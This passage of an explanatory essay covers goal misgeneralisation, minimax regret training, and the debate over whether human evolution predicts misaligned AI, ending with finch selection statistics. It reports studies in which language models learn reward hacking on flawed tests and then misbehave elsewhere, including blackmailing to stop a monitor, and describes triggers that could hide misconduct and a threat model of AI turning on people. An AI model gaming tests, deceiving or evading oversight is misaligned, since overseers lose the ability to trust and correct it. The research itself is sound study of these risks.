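Friedl and colleagues mainly ask whether developers can train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and a system learns to match the labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The system may learn either rule, and the two give different answers on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes that follow a learnable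 pattern, training favours the second rule, because only a system that reproduces the mistakes earns the full reward.

### When the corrective levels are too rare

The definition of ambiguity requires the two goals to agree in all the training conditions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show that a proxy can also survive training when pursuing it earns less reward in a few levels. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy scores substantially below the maximum on the true goal. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is an example.

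Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average score but in practice stops a little short of it. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall, there is a policy that scores well enough in training but afterwards pursues the proxy perfectly, at the expense of the true goal.

Suppose each level has a top score of 1, 1 per cent of the training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end, and training may stop at any average score within 0.05 of the best. Suppose also that running right always reaches a coin at the end and never reaches one elsewhere. The table compares two policies that could result.

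| Policy | Average score in training | Average score when 90% of coins are elsewhere | Largest loss on any level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs right | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Goes to the coin, a little clumsily | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both would pass, and running right has the higher average. The theorem does not imply that training will produce an agent that runs right, because a more skilful coin collector could score 1.

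Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. In the corner game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the dish game, the cheese is usually on a dish. The key game has keys and chests. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key games, but only about 1 per cent in the dish game. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

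### Training where the agent falls furthest short

The last column of the table suggests another way to train. An agent's *regret* on a level is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible score there:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

*Minimax regret* training searches for the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. In the table, it would select the clumsy coin collector, whose largest regret is 0.05, over the policy of running right, whose largest regret is 1.

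Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that if a policy's largest regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its average score on any later mix of levels is within that margin of the best possible, as long as those levels could have appeared in training. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum is 0. A policy within 0.05 of that minimum scores at most 0.05 below the best possible on any level, and therefore on average over any mix.

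Regret also avoids a problem with scoring an agent by its worst result, as one might score a circuit that has to work on every chip. If a wall cuts the mouse off from the cheese, every policy scores 0 on that level. The worst result is then 0 whatever the agent does elsewhere, so it can't be used to rank policies. Regret on that level is also 0, so training can concentrate on levels where the agent could do better.

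In practice, a second program has to find the levels with high regret while the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two existing methods. Prioritised level replay draws levels from the ordinary training mix and keeps those on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it has kept. Both methods require the best possible score on each level. The researchers either calculated it exactly by solving the maze or substituted the highest score the agent had achieved on that level.

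In the corner game, when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods trained agents to go to the cheese, but ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it worked only if its random changes could create some.

Estimating regret from past scores was less reliable. In the distinguishing levels of the key game, chests are scarce and agents seldom get a high score by luck. The highest score so far was therefore well below the best possible, so the estimate of regret was too low. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result, which can be worked out for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

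The method does not require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but it assumes that training can include situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption may fail where it matters most, because designers are more likely to get the reward wrong in unusual cases they have not thought about.

### Selection by a partly accurate test

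In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) studied what happens when the score used for selection only partly reflects true value. He simulated a population of AI models, each with a set of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how much it helps the model on a test and another for its true value to the world. In each generation, models with higher test scores are more likely to leave copies.

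The correlation between the two numbers, ρ (rho), measures how accurate the test is. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it helps on the test but has negative true value. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25 per cent when the test is unrelated to true value and about 10 per cent when their correlation, ρ, is 0.8. Selection on an unrelated test raised the share to about 35 per cent, because it removed beliefs that scored badly, whether they were good or harmful. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs remained. Average test scores ended between 0.39 and 0.43 whatever the correlation, so nobody could have told a good outcome from a bad one from the scores alone.

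Stronger selection made the population settle faster but hardly changed its final state. When Eicher let random new beliefs enter in each generation, stronger selection raised the final test score from 0.70 to 0.96 but slightly lowered true value.

He also drew beliefs from three groups: benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive group supplied 10 per cent of beliefs at the start, deceptive beliefs made up 32 per cent at the end. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of selection, because the final figure also includes high-scoring harmful beliefs from the other two groups.

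Finally, Eicher changed the test during the simulation. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when he made no other change. Making the test more accurate over time reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with random new beliefs reduced the share by 8.7 points and raised true value. Eicher concludes that this combination also improved test scores, but his statistics show no significant change in them.

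The simulation used no real AI system. The simulated beliefs have fixed values and act independently, and Eicher chose the three groups himself. Selecting harder on an inaccurate test does not make up for its inaccuracy, and this is the result that depends least on these choices.

### Rewarding a language model for exploiting tests

Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, they often use automatic checkers that score the final answer, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes. If a checker is flawed, a model may learn to get the reward without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The hacking itself is not a mismatch, because the flaw is in the score, but what a model learns from it can spread to situations unrelated to the checker.

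In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether exploiting flawed tests spreads to misconduct in unrelated situations, as Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2025. They gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by exploiting flaws in how the tests worked, and hinted at those flaws in its instructions. To measure misconduct elsewhere, they had another AI model hold test conversations with it and rate its conduct in eight respects, such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests. They also used two scenarios, one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one in which it could falsely accuse a colleague for its own benefit. The overall score was the average of these ten measures.

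Misconduct rose at about the point in training when the model began to exploit the tests, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to exploit them. Misconduct was also lower when the model trained on a version of the problems with the flaws repaired, so reinforcement learning on programming problems was not enough to cause the rise.

Other researchers have found a weaker effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, also tried to reproduce the Anthropic result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. According to *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, they trained four openly available models, which consistently learned to exploit the tests but did not consistently misbehave elsewhere. The spread of misbehaviour beyond the tests therefore seems to depend on the model or the training set-up.

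### How the framing of the task matters

Jose and Stastny also trained models with an added instruction that passing the tests was the only goal and that exploiting them was acceptable. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. The models still learned to exploit the tests, but elsewhere they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned such exploits.

The reward was the same with and without the instruction, so the reward alone did not determine what the models learned. One possible explanation is that rewarding a model for exploiting a test without permission reinforces two habits, seeking the highest score and disregarding what people want. When the model has permission, exploiting the test does not go against anyone's wishes, so the reward would reinforce the second habit less.

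An instruction works only if whoever runs the training includes it. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether earlier training could have the same effect. They trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, and judged its own exploits more leniently. But when it learned to exploit tests, it misbehaved more than models that had not seen the documents. Its overall misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

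In another case, documents did influence later training. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After being trained on these documents and trained to exploit tests, the model judged actions by their consequences much more often, although neither step had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one the model already has, such as a link between cheating and other bad behaviour. They did not test this explanation directly, and a larger or better-designed set of documents might have overridden the existing association. All these results come from one model and one set of problems.

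It is also uncertain how reliable the added instruction is. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from it. A reader pointed out in the comments on their post that models told to exploit the tests had the highest average rate of misconduct. The reply was that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the further concern that common remedies can hide misconduct behind triggers in the context. If so, a model could pass tests that lack the trigger and misbehave when it meets the trigger in use.

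### When training generalises as intended

A change in conditions does not usually cause goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agents coped with thousands of new layouts, and randomly placing a few of the coins during training largely corrected their goal. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a game where an agent collects apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step games. It kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and so collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

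A few examples can be enough for a model to handle some changes to its task. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then did a sum. It also handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. It went wrong only when there were no unknowns, asking questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples had included a question to the user, so none showed that the model could answer without asking one.

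As with the evolved circuits, variety in training helps only if it covers the relevant conditions, and the original CoinRun levels didn't vary the position of the coin, which was always on the right. In a maze game where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues varied its position over progressively larger areas during training. Agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they still relied partly on its usual location until the area was quite large.

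Sometimes an agent's own progress creates the new conditions. In another game from Shah and colleagues, an agent gets rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became skilful, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time, until further training led it to leave enough standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent cut down the last one and could not recover.

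## Human beings, contraception and the aim of evolution

After researchers moved the coin, the CoinRun agents kept running to the right. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think something similar happened to human beings. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were better at spreading their genes, yet people enjoy sweeteners with almost no calories and use contraception when they have sex. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that selecting for a result need not produce anything that aims at that result, and they expect the same of AI training.

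Other writers have objected to nearly every step of this argument. The dispute is hard to follow because it mixes three questions: what selection favoured, what drives it produced, and what those drives now cause.

### From taste buds to AI training

Yudkowsky took the idea of the adaptation executer from Tooby and Cosmides. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), he applied it to the human taste for sugar and fat, which were scarce fifty thousand years ago and are plentiful in rich countries today. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would never eat a biscuit unless they were starving.

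Yudkowsky compared the taste bud with a Phillips screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but it will not reshape itself to fit a slotted screw, because that intention was only ever in the designer's head. He therefore distinguished a thing's cause, its shape and its consequences, which correspond to the three questions above. The cause of the taste bud is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate it and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of what they have just eaten. Its consequence today may be too much chocolate, weight gain and fewer children, the reverse of the effect for which it was selected.

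Yudkowsky and Soares made this into a warning for AI developers in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' summary, the warning appears in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, explains the reasoning in more detail, using the example of squirrels hoarding nuts. A squirrel could in principle store food as part of a plan to spread its genes, but it would need a brain that understood winter, hunger and mating. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any such brain existed. Those with a slight urge to bury nuts survived more often, so squirrels evolved that urge without a plan behind it.

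They explain human taste in the same way. Genes could easily connect the sensation of sweetness to pleasure, which already guided behaviour. Connecting pleasure to the idea of nutrition would have required genes that built the idea first. People therefore desire sweetness, which was a proxy for nutrition, which was itself a proxy for having children. Beavers show how closely a drive can follow its cue. They plug holes when they hear running water, and in experiments they ignored leaks they could see but not hear.

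Most AI systems learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a neural network to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares think this also tends to pick the mechanism that improves the score soonest, whether or not the developers wanted it. For example, if developers reward a chatbot when users approve of its answers, "help the user" and "get the user's approval" fit the training data equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares think current chatbots have learned the second, and so flatter users. They expect a much more capable system to pursue goals that would seem pointless to people, and to cause human extinction as a side effect.

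### Whether selection scored fitness or traits

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, answered earlier versions of this argument in 2023 by objecting to the premise that evolution optimised people for genetic fitness. In his view, selection optimises traits, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

He illustrated this with a breeder who likes light-coloured moths. In a simplified model, one gene with a light and a dark version sets their colour. The breeder has 100 moths and lets all the light ones breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation.

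| Moths | Number | Number that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The population started with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. The fitness of the light version is 5,400 divided by 120, or 45, and the fitness of the dark version is 2,600 divided by 80, or 32.5. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say the breeder is optimising the moths for fitness. The breeder wants light moths, and the two fitness values measure how strongly the breeding favours them. If the breeder wanted dark moths instead, the same population would have a fitness of 30 for the light version and 42.5 for the dark one.

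Sotala argued that the equations stay the same when birds do the selecting. Selection favoured dark peppered moths in soot and pale ones in clean air, so he concluded that it had no single target. He also described bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote. While they are rare, they kill their competitors and spread. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that stop making it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, and a new toxin-producer can spread.

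He contrasted this with training an AI system to classify pictures, where the developers use the same criterion throughout. He argued that if training resembles evolution at all, such a system should be more likely than people to keep doing what it was selected for.

The AI researcher Leo Gao replied that the breeder and the birds differ in what causes what. The breeder decides on light moths first, and light moths have high fitness as a result. In the wild, the environment determines which colour is hard to see, and that colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. Wild moths change colour in step with what helps them survive. If they became lighter or darker without regard to survival, there would be no reason to say that selection scored survival and reproduction.

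Gao compared this with AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic might win early in training because the opponents are weak, then stop winning once they learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program that is rewarded for winning and then, for a while, for losing.

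Gao's argument is stronger. Making the toxin is a tactic, and the bacteria that leave the most descendants spread at every stage of the cycle. In the scoring formula, the target changes while the score stays the same, as it did for the moths. Sotala is right that no single set of traits was ever the target, and that the breeder's case differs because the preference for a colour is the score there. But changing targets do not make AI training unlike evolution, since a game-playing program also faces them.

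### Whether humans are a success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell accepted that evolution has something like a score and argued that humans do extremely well on it. He proposed counting copies of a species' genes, a measure on which humans outscore a typical species of great ape by a factor of more than 10,000. A species that became so intelligent that it stopped reproducing would have died out. Cannell pointed out that nobody has found the ruins of extinct dinosaur or elephant civilisations, as one might expect if this were common.

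A writer using the name TekhneMakre objected that selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 5 per cent more offspring than other animals, but the gene also lowers every animal's reproduction, by 20 per cent once the whole species has it. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to every animal. Each then leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before, so a previously steady population shrinks by 16 per cent a generation. Sotala gave a similar real case, in which bushes evolve trunks to shade their neighbours and become a forest of trees that produce less fruit than the bushes did.

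Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, which limits genes like this one. In their later exchange, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), TekhneMakre answered that most of the selection that shaped people was among individuals in the human lineage. If so, the size of the human population is the wrong measure of whether people pursue what selection favoured. TekhneMakre also argued that people developed technology for their own purposes, with little thought of spreading their genes, and that it happened to increase their numbers.

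Comparisons between species also depend on what one counts. The species with the most individuals may be *Pelagibacter communis*, a tiny marine bacterium with some 10²⁸ members. Plants, mostly trees, have the most mass. Algae and grasses account for most of the energy that flows through living things, while humans control the most energy if one includes power stations and engines. Natural selection gives no reason to prefer any of these measures, so choosing one because humans do well on it assumes the conclusion.

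Cannell replied that the choice doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure. Cannell is right that humans have not failed. The drives that selection gave them are only proxies for spreading genes, yet they have not led to extinction. But this is a single case, and nobody would be here to discuss it if it had gone the other way. The lack of ruined civilisations adds little evidence, because it may mean only that intelligence of this kind rarely evolves.

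By the end, TekhneMakre had come to a view close to Symons's, doubting that evolution has a goal people could depart from. The comparison with AI requires only a process that selected strongly for one thing and produced minds that pursue another, so it doesn't depend on evolution having a goal.

### The drives that selection produced

Yudkowsky wrote that contraception was among the new technologies that broke the link between human behaviour and reproductive fitness. Sotala thought this gave too much weight to sex. Infants need years of care to survive, so a desire for sex alone would never have been enough to pass on genes. He said that people also want to have children and to look after them, and that they have always weighed these desires against other things they want.

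His evidence came from David Lancy's book *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, because carrying and guarding an extra child was hard for people who were always on the move. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children to a family. Lancy argues that foragers have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, whose children soon start to work. Sotala also cited the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers, in which case smaller families may be an old response to conditions that have come back.

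The anthropological evidence supports only part of this. Foragers certainly limited the number of children they raised. But the Tapirapé also grew crops, so they are a poor example of foragers. Ache women living in the forest also bore about eight children each. When Gillian Bentley and colleagues compared traditional societies in 1993, foragers averaged 5.6 births per woman and intensive farmers 6.6. The difference is in the direction Sotala described, but both averages are far above those of rich countries today.

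One of Sotala's readers also objected that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. Contraception prevents the pregnancy, so people with the same wishes as before can have far fewer children. Sotala agreed that the two were not equivalent.

Many people still want children for their own sake. Sotala cited a 2022 study in which 78 per cent of those polled had or wanted children. In *A lot of people want kids*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that wanting children is different from wanting to spread one's genes. They imagine that doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecules that made the child immune to every disease and changed nothing else. They expect that most parents would eventually accept, although the child would then carry none of their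 genes. This is a guess about a treatment nobody has been offered, but people who adopt already show that the desire to raise a child doesn't depend on shared DNA.

Some human drives have carried over well to modern life. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people still recognise status and compete for it, whether its sign is money, technical skill or military success. This is evidence that new technology doesn't misdirect every old drive. But status was a proxy for leaving descendants, so the drive for status can remain intact but no longer lead people to have more of them.

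The two sides disagree least about the drives. Gao granted that people still have, more or less, the drives they were selected for, and Yudkowsky assumes the same in his account of taste. Cannell is the main exception. He argued that people have always wanted to reproduce as explicitly as they could, and gave the example of an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. In the conditions of his time, such a man would be pursuing something very close to inclusive genetic fitness. The imagined treatment is meant to separate his goal from genetic fitness, because it would give him healthy descendants without his DNA.

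### What those drives now cause

The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide had about 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries were below that.

These figures don't show that people have stopped doing what they were selected to do. Human numbers hardly grew through most of prehistory, so the average woman must have raised only slightly more than two children to adulthood, however many she bore. Even the thousandfold growth of the last ten thousand years required only about 2.03 surviving children per woman, assuming a generation of 25 years. Because most children now survive, the world average is still above that, though many countries are below it.

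The clearer evidence is that people have far fewer children than they could. A couple with modern food and medicine could raise six or eight children, but few try. Some sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children with very little effort, about a hundred times as many as a typical father. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sperm banks have to pay their donors. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would pay the banks. Sotala explained their lack of interest by the absence of sperm banks while human desires were evolving. This explanation describes a mismatch, and his opponents could accept it in full.

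Selection may eventually change these habits. Suppose that one woman in ten belongs to a community where women have three children each, while everybody else has 1.5, and that all children follow their parents' example. The ratio of community members to everybody else doubles every generation, so the community is in the majority after four. But if half of its children leave and adopt the habits of the rest, its share slowly falls. So we can't tell from low birth rates in one generation where the population will settle. That depends on how faithfully people pass on a wish for large families, through genes or upbringing.

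Sweeteners are a less convincing example than contraception. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (2025) objects to the book's example of sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar makes people fat and less fertile. Replacing sugar with sucralose avoids some of that harm, and so brings people closer to what selection favoured. People also don't crave sucralose without limit or starve because they prefer it to food.

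The objection is correct about the effect on well-fed people. But the sweetener would taste just as sweet to a starving person, and it would be useless to them. The drive is for sweetness in both cases, and whether following it helps or harms a person depends on how much food there is. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the drive but weakens their suggestion that new technology takes people further and further from reproductive success.

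### How much follows for AI

After arguing with Gao, Sotala separated two versions of the argument from evolution. Sotala accepted the weaker version, that a behaviour selected for its effects may continue when it no longer has them. Developers who train an AI system to pursue a goal in one setting therefore can't assume that it will pursue the same goal in a very different one. Sotala rejected the stronger version, that human history gives positive reason to expect the system to depart from the goal beyond recognition.

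The weaker version is well supported. Human beings provide evidence that the CoinRun agents can't, because those agents may have been unable to understand what their reward was for. People can understand genetic fitness and know that selection favoured it, and most still don't make it their aim. A system that understood its training perfectly might likewise not aim to do what the training rewarded.

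Gao thought the weaker version was enough to justify the concern. He distinguished drives that are little more than fixed behaviour, such as breathing, from abstract ones, such as curiosity or the fear of death, which leave a person to work out what to do. Abstract drives can lead to new actions when circumstances change. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people with the same drives eventually eradicated smallpox. Similarly, the same drive might lead an AI system to please people while they could switch it off and to kill them once they no longer could.

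Sotala replied that people of any period would have understood the wish to destroy a disease and might have cheered. He thought we would generally be happy with the result if AI systems extended their drives to new situations in that way. But people in the past would have cheered because they feared disease as we do. His example is reassuring only if the system already shares our drives, which is the point in dispute.

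He also argued that developers could train a system from the start to care about one thing, such as human wellbeing, whereas selection gave people many competing desires. People still care for their children, which selection favoured, so such a system might keep its goal even more reliably. But a training algorithm can score only what a system does, not how much it cares, and a chatbot that cares about its users can behave in training exactly like one that only wants their approval. Developers also train one language model with several kinds of reward, which makes it less like Sotala's picture classifier.

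In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list ways in which AI training is unlike evolution. Natural selection could shape the brain only through about 750 megabytes of DNA, whereas gradient descent directly adjusts billions of numbers in the network. They think the small genome favoured simple solutions, and that real friendliness may have been a simpler way to seem a good friend than a full set of instructions for deception. Gradient descent has room for many more patterns, so they think it is less likely to produce real friendliness.

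The differences between evolution and AI training can also weaken the argument. Squirrels came to hoard by instinct because they had no concept of winter to which a desire could attach. A language model learns from human writing and may already have some concept of human welfare when developers begin to reward it for being helpful. Some readers of the book have argued that this should make it easier to point the system at the right goal. The part of the argument that relies on the squirrels' ignorance is then much weaker. The rewards could still teach the model to win people's approval rather than help them, since the model has both concepts.

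Quintin Pope disputed another part of the comparison, the idea that AI abilities will leap ahead as human abilities did. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he wrote that each generation of animals goes through billions of learning steps, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Selection then only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. He thinks the sudden rise in human abilities had causes specific to evolution and is a poor guide to AI training. If he is right, developers may have more time to notice and correct a wrong goal, but that doesn't make a wrong goal less likely to arise.

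Reviewers have not always kept these parts separate. Lawfare's 2025 review presents the craving for ice cream and crisps as the book's analogy for the difficulty of steering an AI system's goals. The craving is evidence that such a failure can happen, but not of how likely it is in a system trained differently or how much harm would follow.

Cannell limits his more hopeful reading to whole populations, in which many people depart from what selection favoured but their departures partly cancel out. He expects a world with many AI systems to be safer for the same reason. He compared one system taking over the world to a single medieval person gaining magical powers. He put the chance that that person's world would still do reasonably well by evolution's standard at 50 to 90 per cent, and accepted that this would mean a high risk of disaster.

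A commenter on Cannell's essay asked how likely a trained system is to fail its intended goal catastrophically if nobody takes special care to prevent it. He would not give a general answer without knowing the training method. He guessed perhaps 50 per cent for the kind of method he expected developers to use, which he thought resembled neither evolution nor the training of current language models. He did not base this figure on human evolution.

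## Working back from traits to what was selected

Sotala and Gao disagreed about what natural selection had favoured in humans, and neither had measurements of the selection itself. Biologists do have such measurements for the finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. Peter and Rosemary Grant and their colleagues began ringing and measuring the birds there in 1973, so they know which ones survived each bad year and how large their beaks were. They still needed a statistical method to find out which feature of the beak had helped birds survive.

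### Finches in a drought and after heavy rain

The medium ground finch (*Geospiza fortis*) lives largely on seeds in the dry season. Almost no rain fell on the island between March 1976 and January 1978. The birds ate the small seeds first, then had to crack the large, hard ones that remained. *Systematics and micro-evolution* (Grant, 1992) reports that 97 of 640 ringed birds survived, and that large birds survived better than small ones.

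A few years later the food changed again. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, brought 1,359 millimetres of rain in 1982–83, ten times the previous record for a wet season. Small seeds went from 20 per cent of total seed weight to more than 80 per cent (Gibbs and Grant, 1987, *Ecological Consequences of an Exceptionally Strong El Nino Event on Darwin's Finches*). In the dry spell that followed, from mid-1984 to the end of 1985, small birds survived better than large ones.

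The table shows each trait's *selection differential*, the average among the survivors minus the average before the deaths. It is given in standard deviations, a measure of how much the trait varies among the birds. Beak depth is the distance from the top of the beak to the bottom.

| Trait | 1976–77 | 1981–82 | 1984–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.18 |
| Beak length | 0.49 | 0.13 | −0.09 (may be chance) |
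| Beak depth | 0.60 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Beak width | 0.49 | 0.08 (may be chance) | −0.21 |
| Birds surviving | 15% | 65% | 36% |

The change reached the next generation. The biologist Peter Boag estimated the heritability of body size at 0.75 and used the breeder's equation, R = h²S, to predict that birds born in 1978 would be 0.40 standard deviations larger than the population before the drought. The actual difference was 0.36 standard deviations.

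All four traits changed in the same direction each time, because a finch that is large in one dimension is usually large in the others. The table therefore can't show whether the drought favoured deep beaks, wide beaks or heavy birds. Candolin had the same difficulty with water boatmen, because the males with large palae were mostly large themselves.

### Separating linked traits

Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to separate a trait's own effect on survival from the effect it only seems to have because it goes along with other traits. Their method uses this equation:

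β = P⁻¹S

S is the list of selection differentials. P is a table of covariances, which record how much each trait varies and how closely each pair of traits varies together. Multiplying S by the inverse of P corrects for the correlations between the measured traits and gives β (beta), a list of *selection gradients*. A trait's gradient measures how much relative survival changes when that trait increases and the other measured traits stay the same.

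For two traits measured in standard deviations, with a correlation of r between them, the equation becomes:

β₁ = (S₁ − rS₂) / (1 − r²)

β₂ = (S₂ − rS₁) / (1 − r²)

Suppose that beak depth rises by 0.6 among the survivors, beak width rises by 0.4, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Then 1 − r² is 0.36, and the gradients are:

β₁ = (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.36 ≈ 0.78

β₂ = (0.4 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.36 ≈ −0.22

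Selection acted against wide beaks, even though the average width rose. Deep beaks tend to be wide, so if depth alone had mattered, width would have risen by 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. It rose by only 0.4, so among birds with equally deep beaks, those with narrower beaks must have survived better.

The same thing happened on Daphne Major. Price, Grant and Gibbs (1984), in *Recurrent patterns of natural selection in a population of Darwin's finches*, applied the method to three periods of high mortality, in 1977, 1980 and 1982. Selection directly favoured heavier bodies and deeper but narrower beaks. Beak length had no detectable effect of its own on survival in 1977, so it probably rose only because the birds that survived for other reasons tended to have longer beaks.

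Seeds partly explain which beaks were selected. CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits* cites independent evidence that birds with deeper beaks could crack larger seeds, but Grant notes that seed-cracking does not explain why narrow beaks helped.

Gradients are also sensitive to small errors when traits are strongly correlated. An average based on 97 survivors can easily be wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation. If width in the example had risen by 0.5 instead of 0.4, its gradient would have been about +0.06, and the selection against it would have vanished. Errors in the two averages partly cancel, because survivors that happen to have deep beaks usually have wide ones too. But with a correlation of 0.95, an error of only 0.05 in the change in width shifts its gradient by about 0.5.

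Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, could not separate the effects of beak depth and width in a later drought because the two traits were so closely correlated (0.861 in males and 0.946 in females). This makes the earlier result for width look less reliable, though a fluke would be unlikely to recur in three separate periods.

### Traits that nobody measured

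Repeating the analysis does not help if the same trait is missing every time. Suppose the worked example had included width but not depth. With one trait, the gradient equals the selection differential, so width would get a gradient of +0.4 when its direct effect is −0.22. The estimate has the wrong sign because it includes the effect of selection on depth. The strength of a finch's jaw muscles, if left unmeasured, might similarly distort the gradient for beak depth.

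The missing trait may be good health. *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Svensson 2023) gives the example of a bird whose long-tailed males mate more often. The tails might attract females, or males in good condition might both grow long tails and win more mates for other reasons. Including condition in the equation would help, but it can't always be measured. In 1982 Malte Andersson tested the effect of the tails themselves in the long-tailed widowbird by shortening some males' tails and lengthening others' with glue. Males with longer tails mated more often, which showed that the tails attracted females.

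A finch's beak is hard to alter, so biologists rely on tests of what different beaks can do. Svensson describes a further complication, in which one measured trait affects survival through another. If a deep beak helps a finch survive only by letting it eat faster, an equation that includes eating speed may give beak depth a selection gradient of zero, even though beak depth still matters because it causes the faster eating.

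Another method predicts how a trait will evolve without measuring every relevant trait. It estimates how far genetic differences in the trait vary with genetic differences in survival and reproduction. But as Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) explain, it cannot separate selection on the trait itself from selection on something linked to it, so although it suits forecasting, it is of little use for finding out what was selected for.

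### From selection now to selection then

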